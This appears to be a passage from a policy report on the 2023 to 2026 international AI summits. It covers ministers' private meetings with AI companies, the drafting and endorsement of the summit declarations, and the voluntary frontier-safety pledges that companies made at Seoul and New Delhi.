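Private meetings around the summit mostly can't have produced the investment announcements. As cafetech pointed out in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, Macron revealed France's investment plan in a television interview on the Sunday evening, so the investors had committed themselves before the Élysée meeting took place. The newsletter concluded that the presidency had turned the summit into a promotional campaign for France. Macron did court investors. In his speech closing the first day, he greeted them and entrepreneurs together with heads of state (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). The summit may still have given investors a deadline for deciding, but that effect would not have depended on private meetings.

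Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had ten meetings on the two days of the summit, according to his department (DSIT, 2025). Seven were on the Monday, with senior people from Amazon, Anthropic, ARM, Google DeepMind, InstaDeep, Mozilla and OpenAI. On the Tuesday he met the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal and, in a joint meeting, two British AI start-ups.

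Anthropic's meeting came closest to producing a result. The register lists its purpose as discussing an "upcoming" memorandum of understanding, which Kyle signed with the company three days later. The non-binding agreement covered, among other things, the use of Anthropic's Claude models in public services and joint research with Britain's AI safety institute. But the word "upcoming" shows that the deal was already well advanced, and the summit meeting was one of several, since Kyle also met the company in January and March.

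### Signing on the margins in New Delhi

India's summit produced the clearest example of a deal made on the margins. On 20 February 2026, India joined Pax Silica, a pact the US State Department had launched the previous December, according to Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026). Its members aim to secure the supply chains behind AI, including those for chips and critical minerals. S. Krishnan, the top official in India's electronics and IT ministry, signed for India. The US ambassador, Sergio Gor, and a State Department under-secretary, Jacob Helberg, signed for the United States. The three also signed a bilateral addendum, the "India-U.S. AI Opportunity Partnership", at a special event on the summit's margins, according to PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026).

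The two governments clearly brought about this agreement themselves, and the summit probably contributed little more than a venue and a date. Asianet Newsable's *India joins US-led Pax Silica, chooses to win on AI and tech* (2026) traces the signing to a critical-minerals meeting that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, convened earlier that month and India's foreign minister attended. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) presents it as another sign that the two countries were repairing relations after a turbulent year, and Roy's *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (2026) similarly places it in the context of their disputes over tariffs and energy. This evidence suggests that wider politics made the agreement possible. The summit then brought Helberg to Delhi in a week when India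 wanted good news about AI.

Pax Silica was separate from the New Delhi Declaration, but readers who saw both in the news the same week could easily mistake the pact for an agreement by the whole summit.

Modi also held a roundtable with chief executives the day before the signing. A press photograph in Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026) is good evidence that the meeting took place. The caption names Modi and the venue but none of the executives. Such pictures help a prime minister show that the industry came to him, and help companies show investors and rivals that he listens to them. But the photograph doesn't show whether Modi negotiated with the executives or listened to prepared remarks.

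### What the records catch and miss

Britain's published records of ministers' meetings allow a rough test of how well official records capture private access, and they capture the preparations quite well. The DSIT (2024) register for the last quarter of 2023 lists 27 entries between 12 and 30 October in which Jonathan Berry, a junior minister, discussed the AI Safety Summit. Twenty were with single companies, including Mistral and xAI, which both later joined the closed session. Three were roundtables, and only four were with other groups or individuals. Connected by Data, the campaign that had helped to organise the critical open letter, met him on 30 October, the day the letter went out and two days before the summit opened. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, had met OpenAI and DeepMind about the summit three weeks earlier.

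The difference in dates matters more than the difference in numbers, because a company that talked to a minister on 9 October could still hope to affect the plans. By 30 October the guest list was final and officials had presumably finished most of the drafting.

The registers list almost no meetings during the summit itself. The UK Government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, October to December 2023* (2024) has one entry for 2 November, with Musk's companies Tesla, SpaceX and X Corp, on AI and the technology ecosystem. It is unclear whether this refers to the public interview or a separate talk. The session with nine AI companies is missing, so anyone relying on the register alone would conclude that Sunak met no AI company that day except Musk's. Donelan has no entries for the two days. A separate list from DSIT (2024) does include a meeting on 2 November between Angela McLean, the government's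 chief scientific adviser, and the American company Scale AI. Officials probably record separate appointments and leave out sessions of an event. Britain had also published the names of the companies in the closed session, so it was not hiding them.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) cleared Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, to become a paid adviser to Anthropic, on condition that he did not lobby the British government. The committee, which vets the jobs that former ministers take, described his dealings with the company in office as limited. It counted one roundtable, in May 2023, and wrote that he "may have come across" Anthropic at larger events such as the AI Safety Summit. According to the British government's own statement, Anthropic attended a closed session that Sunak chaired at that summit, which the letter does not mention. The committee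 might well have reached the same view had it mentioned the session, since it was looking for decisions that favoured Anthropic in particular and the Cabinet Office knew of none.

Freedom-of-information requests can reveal more than registers, including what people discussed. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) reported on redacted papers about Kyle's meetings during the Paris summit. The papers differ from the register in important ways.

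| Whom Kyle met | Purpose in the DSIT register | What Tech.eu found in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The coming memorandum and the UK's AI ecosystem | The Paris summit and the direction of future summits |
| Sam Altman and colleagues, OpenAI | The AI ecosystem and UK AI policy | Digital government, including the planned digital wallet; Clifford was there too |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The UK's AI ecosystem and AI policy | Digital inclusion; Kyle asked for a further talk on AI that matches humans at any task |

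Only Amodei's entry bears on the summits. During one of them, the head of a leading AI company privately discussed the future of the series with a cabinet minister, and nothing in the public register indicates this. The entry is good evidence that Kyle heard Amodei out, but not that he took his advice, and Britain was not going to host the next summit anyway.

In response to a request, officials released most of the Scottish Government's *Correspondence relating to the UK Government's AI safety summit* (2023), but withheld some material under exemptions for frank advice, confidential communications and draft documents. Those exemptions are defensible, since officials will write down less of their advice if they expect it to be published. But showing that a company or government had changed a text would require the drafts.

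Sometimes there is nothing to release because no one took minutes. Byline Times found this was true of Sunak's meetings with media owners and editors in the summer of 2023, though the meetings were registered. Political advisers' contacts with companies are even harder to trace, because advisers do not have to declare them. Hiru News' *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses* describes how Varun Chandra, the business adviser to Sunak's successor Keir Starmer, had such contacts while seeking investment from Silicon Valley. Britain's lobbying register does not cover them either, because it lists consultants who lobby for paying clients and leaves out a company's own executives.

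The remaining evidence comes from participants and the press. Clifford's evidence to MPs is the fullest account of the Bletchley session. He gave it within a week and under questioning, which is an advantage over most memoirs, but he was also defending his own work. Reporters are independent, but they are usually not in the room or rely on one guest, as with the Paris dinner. Much of the best evidence is also British, so Britain may look unusually open to companies only because its meetings are unusually well documented.

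### Access as bargain, access as capture

Clifford argued for private sessions because of what the governments needed to discuss. He told the MPs that companies cannot properly test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or mount a serious cyberattack, because governments hold much of the relevant knowledge and keep it secret. Competition was adding to the problem. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant rival, but would face heavy pressure to release its successor early. In a closed meeting, officials can speak about security and each company can see its competitors accept the same expectation, which would have been harder in a public session with 28 governments.

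Kak described the same arrangement as "a complete industry capture of this conversation". She worried that if companies set the tone, even the regulation that follows would entrench them. Hall and Ray, in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, likewise thought that American technology companies had helped turn the discussion towards catastrophic risk. Critics can point out that the text leaves developers to devise their own tests. They can also point out that Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, took a job in external affairs at Anthropic, according to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on his case. Clifford later joined the company too, a move openDemocracy criticised in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI*.

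Those moves justify suspicion about how close the two sides had become, and stricter rules on such jobs. But they are weak evidence about the 2023 statement, because a later job can follow from a good working relationship as easily as from a favour. Capture also doesn't easily explain why the text hedges the governments' commitments at least as heavily as the companies'. Governments would act "depending on their circumstances", share results "where possible" or "appropriately", and develop standards "in due course". The eleven governing parties had different laws, and one of them, the EU, was still negotiating its AI Act, so they had plenty of reasons to keep the language loose without any company asking them to.

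Clifford's argument also has a gap. Britain could have kept details of how to test for biological weapons confidential and still published which companies commented on the statement and what they asked for.

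## How are the declarations negotiated, and why did some countries refuse to sign?

Governments rarely publish draft declarations, which would reveal much that registers of meetings do not. But the European Commission needs EU member states' approval before it endorses a summit text, and some of the paperwork for that approval is public, so outsiders can follow part of the drafting.

### The five texts

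The four summits produced five joint texts, because leaders and ministers in Seoul each endorsed their own.

| Text | Endorsers | What it says about severe risk | Strongest verb, and what it applies to | Deadline | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Resolve": to intensify cooperation and support a research network | None | Another meeting in 2024 |
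| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Names none | "Will": include a wide range of groups in discussions | None | The Paris summit; cooperation between AI safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | "Committed": to AI education and innovation. On risk thresholds, only "plan" | Threshold proposals before the Paris summit | More scientific reports; shared testing methods |
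| Paris Statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union at the close | Names none | "Reaffirmed their commitment": to start a UN dialogue and scientific panel | None | Four other international meetings |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at release | Names none | "Remain committed": to "advancing our shared aspirations" | None | None named |

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments "resolve" to cooperate more, support research and keep talking. These are easy commitments, so the strong verb means little. The governments are more careful about taking action, promising to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The declaration uses "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" five times in total. Qualifiers like these usually mean that some government wanted room to do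 less, but we can't tell which one without the drafts.

The same pattern appears in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers are "committed" to AI education and to helping small firms get AI resources, but on risk thresholds they "plan to collaborate" with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* made this plan sound much firmer than it was. The Seoul statement is the only one of the five texts that gives governments a task with a deadline, so it is the easiest to check.

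The leaders' *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government, only "notes" the safety pledges that companies made at the same summit.

The word "risk" (counting "risk-based") occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, three times in the Seoul leaders' text and more than 20 times in the ministers' statement. It occurs once in the Paris statement, about the integrity of information, and never in the New Delhi Declaration, which also lacks the words "safety" and "governance". Counting words is a crude test, because a text can deal with a danger under another name. The New Delhi text does mention "potential security aspects", but it says only that understanding them better "remains important".

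The New Delhi declaration mostly lists voluntary projects, and it uses the phrase "take note of" six times to introduce them. In diplomatic usage, taking note of something acknowledges it without supporting it. A government could therefore endorse the declaration without endorsing, for example, its Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The EU seems to have done this. It reportedly withheld support from some of the projects because it thought they duplicated UN work, according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group.

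### Who holds the pen

The host drafts the declaration and circulates it. The EU approves non-binding texts in two steps, first letting the Commission join the discussions and later approving the wording. For the Seoul summit it had to combine these steps because the South Korean and British organisers told the Commission only "at a late stage" that there would be anything to sign, according to the Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024).

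The Commission showed member states the drafts of the Seoul texts on 8 May 2024 and submitted revised versions on 13 May, eight days before the summit. The revisions reflected the member states' comments, so governments other than the two hosts influenced the texts, although the record does not show which phrases they changed. The Council also proposed letting the Commission accept later changes that did not affect the substance of the EU's positions.

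France started much earlier. A working group on AI governance met for seven months before the Paris summit, with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, according to its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. One of its aims was to map existing rules and initiatives. The clearest trace of that work in the Paris statement is one sentence, which records that participants "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance".

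Of the summit declarations, the New Delhi Declaration has the best-documented drafting. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) lists an EU file on opening the discussions, dated 15 January 2026. By 10 February the member states had a version marked "revised", in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Three days later they received the same wording for approval in the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), a restricted document that the German news service Table.Media put online.

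The final declaration differs from the 10 February draft only in small corrections, such as changing "in complimentarily with" to "in complementarity with" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster". The draft's list of endorsing countries was still a placeholder reading A, B, C. The governments had therefore settled the wording at least nine days before the leaders' meeting on 19 February, and any later dispute can only have been about whether to sign.

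According to DGA Group, negotiators renamed a planned "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools, the "Trusted AI Commons". The new name is already in the 10 February draft, so the change came earlier. DGA Group thinks the text was softened "under external pressure" but doesn't name the source. The United States is an obvious candidate, given how its officials talked about safety, but no public draft shows who asked for the change.

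DGA Group also points out that "inclusivity", a central theme of Modi's address, is missing from the declaration. This is weaker evidence of a dispute, because Modi gave the address after the wording was settled and the word may never have been in the draft.

### What Brazil wanted in New Delhi

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, argued in New Delhi that the United Nations should lead AI governance. On 19 February he told the summit that no other forum could replace "the universality of the United Nations", according to the Brazilian-Arab news agency ANBA.

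The position had recent support. In July 2025, under Brazil's chairmanship, the BRICS group of emerging economies had called for global governance of AI under UN leadership (Cardoso, 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*). India belongs to the group, as do China and Russia.

Seven months later, India's own summit text didn't mention the UN. All four earlier texts had mentioned it in some form. Bletchley's referred to the UN development goals, for example, and the Paris statement supported a UN dialogue and scientific panel. The New Delhi text refers only to "existing international and other initiatives" and calls for "multistakeholder engagement".

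Brazil objected partly to the choice of "multistakeholder". In a multilateral system, governments decide, each with a formally equal say, while a multistakeholder system also includes companies and other groups. James Görgen, a Brazilian public-policy specialist, argued on the technology site CircleID that the multistakeholder model favours whoever has the most money. His example was ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, which he thinks corporate interests have captured. The counterargument is that a purely intergovernmental process would also exclude the researchers and campaigners who had complained about being excluded from the summits.

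Görgen also wrote, without giving a source, that Lula was reluctant to sign and that Brazil endorsed the text at the last minute. Dias (2026), in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*, repeated the claim but relied on Görgen for it, so there is only one account. The claim is plausible because Lula had publicly asked for almost exactly what the declaration left out. But by the time he spoke, the draft that left out the UN had been in Brussels for nine days.

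Brazil did not get the summit's backing for the UN's work on AI, but Lula and Modi signed agreements on critical minerals and digital cooperation, and set a target of $20 billion in trade over five years. The UN's work was also going ahead without the summit's support. By the time the declaration came out, the General Assembly had already confirmed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI, according to AFP's report in Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

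### Why China signed at Bletchley and not in Seoul

China took part in the ministers' discussion in Seoul but did not endorse their statement, and it does not seem to have publicly explained why. It was not in the leaders' session, so it had no chance to accept or refuse the leaders' declaration, which refers to protecting "democratic values".

A country can be missing from a declaration without having refused to sign it. Like China, Brazil and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley text but are missing from the Seoul ministers' statement. Brazil was hosting a G20 event that week, and the EU's endorsement arguably covered Ireland. China's case is different because it had a delegation at the meeting.

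The Seoul ministers' statement went further than the Bletchley declaration in describing what governments should do, which may explain why China didn't sign it. The language about danger probably wasn't the reason, since China had already accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley. In the Seoul statement, ministers recognised their role in establishing "frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions, and in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models developed there. These sentences required little of most of the 28 endorsers, which had no frontier developers, but China did have them. Signing would also have meant joining cooperation between AI safety institutes that the United States and its allies had set out the day before, without China.

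This explanation is an inference from the texts, but it fits China's later endorsement of the Paris and New Delhi texts, neither of which asks governments to evaluate AI models.

### Two refusals in Paris

France published the Paris statement without the signatures of the United States or the United Kingdom. Vance's speech at the summit mostly attacked regulation. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and criticised European rules for burdening American companies. A year later, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, described the speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

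This reason for not signing doesn't fit the statement very well, because the text regulates nobody and hardly mentions danger. The Financial Times, relayed by The Wire, had a better explanation. An unnamed official told the paper that Washington disagreed with the wording on international collaboration and multilateralism. The statement is full of such wording. It approvingly lists the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies, and reaffirms a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance. The timing can't have helped either, since the Trump administration was three weeks old and the working group had started under its predecessor.

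Britain gave different reasons. According to The Wire, a government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. The spokesperson added that the government would join only initiatives that served Britain's national interests. The complaint about security has some basis in the text. A footnote in the copy circulated by the Council of the EU limits the declaration to civil uses of AI, and the declaration doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks.

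The United States said the text had too much global governance in it, while Britain said it was too vague on the subject. If both governments meant what they said, France could not have satisfied them with a single edit. Many people suspected that Britain had simply followed Washington.

The New Delhi summit gives some support to that suspicion. Britain endorsed the 2026 declaration, which says less than the Paris statement about governance and almost nothing about national security, so by the standard it applied a year earlier it should have refused again. The clearest difference was that the United States signed this time. Britain and the United States have made the same choice on all five texts, accepting four and refusing the Paris one. But their agreement on the four is weak evidence, because all nine other members of the Seoul leaders' group accepted them too. Britain may also have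 decided that refusing a declaration with so few demands wasn't worth a quarrel with India.

### Why the United States signed in New Delhi

The day after the leaders' meeting, Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," but the United States still endorsed the declaration.

The American endorsement can be reconciled with the government's opposition to global governance, because the declaration contains none. Its signatories promise to respect "national sovereignty" and recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and the text leaves out the UN. Participants from Brookings interpreted the endorsement as support for voluntary cooperation from a government that still opposes global governance.

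The EU read the same text in almost the opposite way. According to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), its endorsement reaffirmed a commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". Diplomats often choose vague wording so that governments can endorse the same text while interpreting it differently. This can help keep them talking, but it gives nobody grounds to accuse a government of breaking its word.

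The United States also had reasons to sign that had little to do with the text. In the same week, it brought India into Pax Silica, its supply-chain pact, and the two governments promised each other an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Refusing to sign India's declaration during the same visit would have been awkward.

### Why the counts differ

Published totals for the New Delhi declaration differ because some count only countries while others count all endorsers, and because governments kept joining. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reports that on 20 February the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said more than 70 had signed and he hoped to pass 80. India then delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures.

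Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration was released on 21 February with the endorsement of 86 countries and two international organisations, which is why the total is given as either 86 or 88. The organisations were the EU and IFAD, the UN's agricultural development fund. The declaration doesn't mention the UN, even though a UN agency endorsed it.

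The Indian embassy in Belgrade published the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration with a list of 89 endorsers. The list includes Bangladesh, which joined late, but not the other two latecomers, Costa Rica and Guatemala. Adding those two gives 91 endorsers, which matches EnterpriseAM's figure of 89 countries and two organisations. "89" can therefore mean either all the endorsers on the embassy's list or only the countries in the later total.

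The reported number of Paris signatories grew in a similar way. ThePrint reported 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union, for a total of 60. The organisation Climate Action later reported 61 countries and the same two bodies, for a total of 63. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, which may include one more late signatory or be a mistake.

### Did more signatures mean a weaker text?

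The summit declarations seem to have become less specific about severe risks as the number of endorsers grew. The Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, with 29 and 28 endorsers, describe these risks in detail. The Paris statement, with 60, barely mentions them, and the New Delhi text, with 88 at its release, doesn't use the word "risk". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told AFP that the wide support for the New Delhi text, especially from the United States, showed that its agenda was "AI-industry approved". The New Delhi endorsers include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and China and the United States, and it's hard to imagine all of them agreeing to anything demanding about a strategic technology.

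But the smallest group does not fit the pattern, because the leaders' text from Seoul is vaguer than the ministers' text. This is the best comparison available, since the summit, the hosts and the American government were the same for both groups, although ministers usually have more room for detail.

The order of events also counts against the claim. The New Delhi wording was settled by 10 February, and Vaishnaw was still collecting signatures ten days later. Governments that joined late could not have weakened a settled text, just as New Zealand didn't change the Bletchley Declaration by joining it a year later. More likely, governments signed because the text was already weak. A host can still weaken a text in advance to attract more signatories, before most of them have any chance to object. Vaishnaw's hope of getting more than 80 signatories suggests that the number mattered to India.

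Which governments a host wants as signatories may matter more than how many. South Korea and Britain got a specific text, but China didn't endorse it. France kept its language on international cooperation, and the United States didn't sign. India's text left that language out, and the United States signed, though Brazil was apparently unhappy. In each case, the preferences of one powerful government explain the result at least as well as the number of signatories does.

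Several other things changed between Seoul and New Delhi. A US administration that had helped set up the network of AI safety institutes gave way to one that wanted to talk about opportunity. Each host also brought its own theme, and essays from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) trace how the series broadened from the dangers of frontier AI at Bletchley to its impact at New Delhi. India wrote the New Delhi declaration. An Indian summit with only 28 guests might well have produced a declaration about access and development too, because the Indian government wanted to talk about those subjects.

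Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was less critical than Kak. He called the New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential" and said governments should build on them to reach binding ones. Governments can do that more easily when a text gives each of them something specific to report on, as the Seoul ministers' statement did.

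## How did the Seoul summit get companies to make pledges?

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to say what level of risk from its models would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. The statement that ministers issued the next day contained no promise as definite as these.

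The companies' promise was easier to give because a few leading firms already had policies of this kind, and because the text let each company set its own threshold and decide whether a model had reached it.

### What the companies promised

The commitments consist of an opening passage and eight numbered clauses. The table below follows the wording in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in a public database of AI policy documents.

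| Part | What each company promises | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit | Whether it appeared, and when |
| Opening | Follow eight best practices, such as red-teaming (attacking its own models to find weaknesses) and protecting model weights | Some of them, such as public reports on what a model can do |
| I | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Only the assessments that the company publishes |
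| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them, and monitor how close its models come | Whether the thresholds exist and are clear |
| III | Say how it will keep risks within the thresholds | Whether there is a plan |
| IV | Say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model | Whether there is a procedure, but rarely whether the company follows it |
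| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | Very little |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Whether it names who is responsible |
| VII | Report publicly on how it applies clauses I–VI, except where this would add to the risk or reveal too much commercial information | Whether reports appear, but not what they omit |
| VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its compliance | Whether there is an explanation |

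Outsiders can therefore check delivery for most of the clauses, but conduct for almost none.

To keep the promise in clause IV, a company has to judge how much risk is intolerable, whether a model has reached that point, and whether its safeguards have brought the risk back down. OpenAI, for example, has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, and OpenAI will not deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. OpenAI itself decides what counts as meaningful and sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks and found that vague wording made it difficult to determine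 whether companies had kept their commitments.

The Seoul text includes a safeguard against this, a note that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But the note does not specify who should be able to make that assessment, and a company could argue that its own staff are enough.

Several other provisions also give companies room:

- The commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose models lag behind could argue that most of the clauses don't apply to it yet.
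- A company may change its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons, so it could raise a threshold and still claim to comply.
- Companies should consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate", but none of them promised to give a government a model to test. The Bletchley testing statement had the same gap.
- Companies should share details that are too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", such as the government of the country where they have their headquarters. None of the 16 had its headquarters in Britain, so the British government had no clear claim to see those details.

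### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary promises to President Biden (AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The opening passage of the Seoul commitments lists the same eight promises as best practices, in the same order and slightly reworded. The White House had consulted 20 governments about the promises, including those of Britain and South Korea, so both Seoul hosts knew them well. Eight more companies made the promises in September 2023, and nine of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already made them.

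The White House list contained no thresholds, no promise to stop and no means of checking compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the promises into 30 indicators and searched companies' public documents for evidence of each. The 16 companies that eventually signed scored 53% on average. A low score may mean that a company did the work without disclosing it, since the companies had mostly not promised to publish it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show completion. The Seoul text partly does this by specifying a document and a deadline.

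METR introduced the idea of thresholds in 2023. Anthropic published the first company policy based on it that September. OpenAI followed later that year, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, the Seoul commitments took inspiration from these three policies.

The British government had adopted the idea before Bletchley. Its technology secretary asked leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, beginning with "responsible capability scaling", according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). On 27 October 2023, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their answers, and the government released its own paper on good practice. The government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish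 safety policies*, says that under capability scaling a company would set out in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify, and what level of dangerous capability would make it slow down or pause, and that several companies were already doing this. Clauses II to IV of the Seoul commitments contain much the same idea, so Britain had the core of the text almost seven months before the summit.

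Less is known about how the two governments turned this into a document that 16 companies would sign, because neither seems to have published any drafts. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the people who created the commitments approached Chinese companies beforehand, having realised that the pledges would mean much less without firms from the second-largest AI power. CSIS reports that selected companies also presented their safety measures to the leaders by video on the day of the announcement, so a company that signed could show heads of government something new.

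The text names nobody to collect the frameworks or judge them after the Paris deadline, and France, the next host, was not one of the governments that announced the commitments.

### Who signed

The first 16 signatories came from six countries:

- **United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- **South Korea:** Naver and Samsung Electronics
- **United Arab Emirates:** G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
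- **Canada:** Cohere
- **China:** Zhipu.ai
- **France:** Mistral AI

Computer Weekly reported that Sunak called it a "world first" for so many leading companies from different parts of the world to agree to the same safety commitments. Seven of the signatories had not made the White House promises, and xAI was the only American company among those seven, which supports his point about the range of countries.

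Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025. The Paris summit opened three days later, so they had little time to meet the original deadline, if it applied to them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the update, and MLex (2025) identified the companies as the chipmaker Nvidia; Magic, a Californian start-up that automates coding and AI research; and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai.

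That made three Chinese signatories out of 20, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance had still not signed. In December 2024, these four and 13 other companies had signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer found that its wording is sometimes identical to the Seoul text, and thinks Seoul directly inspired it. Both pledges cover red-teaming and openness about what models can do. But the Chinese text adds more on data security and open-source models, and it lacks Seoul's focus on red lines and what to do when they are reached. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive while Beijing was trying to show that it welcomed AI. A July 2025 version asks companies to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields" more thoroughly, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) interprets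 as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

### The New Delhi pledges

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a new set of company pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at the opening ceremony of India's summit on 19 February 2026, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, lists 11 signatories, none of them Chinese. Seven had also signed in Seoul (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and four were Indian (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket).

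The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems by the next summit, in Geneva. The information is meant to help governments understand AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to improve how they test their systems in different languages and cultural settings. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through existing channels, such as the OECD's reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct on AI.

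By June 2027 anyone will be able to check whether a company has published usage data, though the pledge as announced sets no minimum level of detail. The promise on languages is much harder to check. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that companies keep "flexibility" in their tools and methods. The promise sets no number of languages and no pass mark, so a company that added tests in a single language could say it had complied. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called the pledge a "massive step forward" but feared it might become a box-checking exercise. They want independent evaluators and regular publication of detailed results.

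Neither New Delhi pledge involves a risk threshold or a promise to stop. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Fortune that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever. He said none of it had reached the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

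The language pledge may yet matter for safety. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cited it in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, its guidance on testing whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks. The forum noted that most such tests are in English, but attackers may write in any language, and a model that behaves safely in English may not do so in others.

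### New promises or a public stamp?

There is a good case that the Seoul summit merely made public commitments out of what leading companies were already doing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before they signed, and the best practices came from the White House list. Amazon said the commitments "in many ways represent the culmination of a multi-year effort", according to AWSInsider (2024). The same is true of New Delhi, at least on usage data, since Anthropic had already been publishing such figures about its Claude models for a year.

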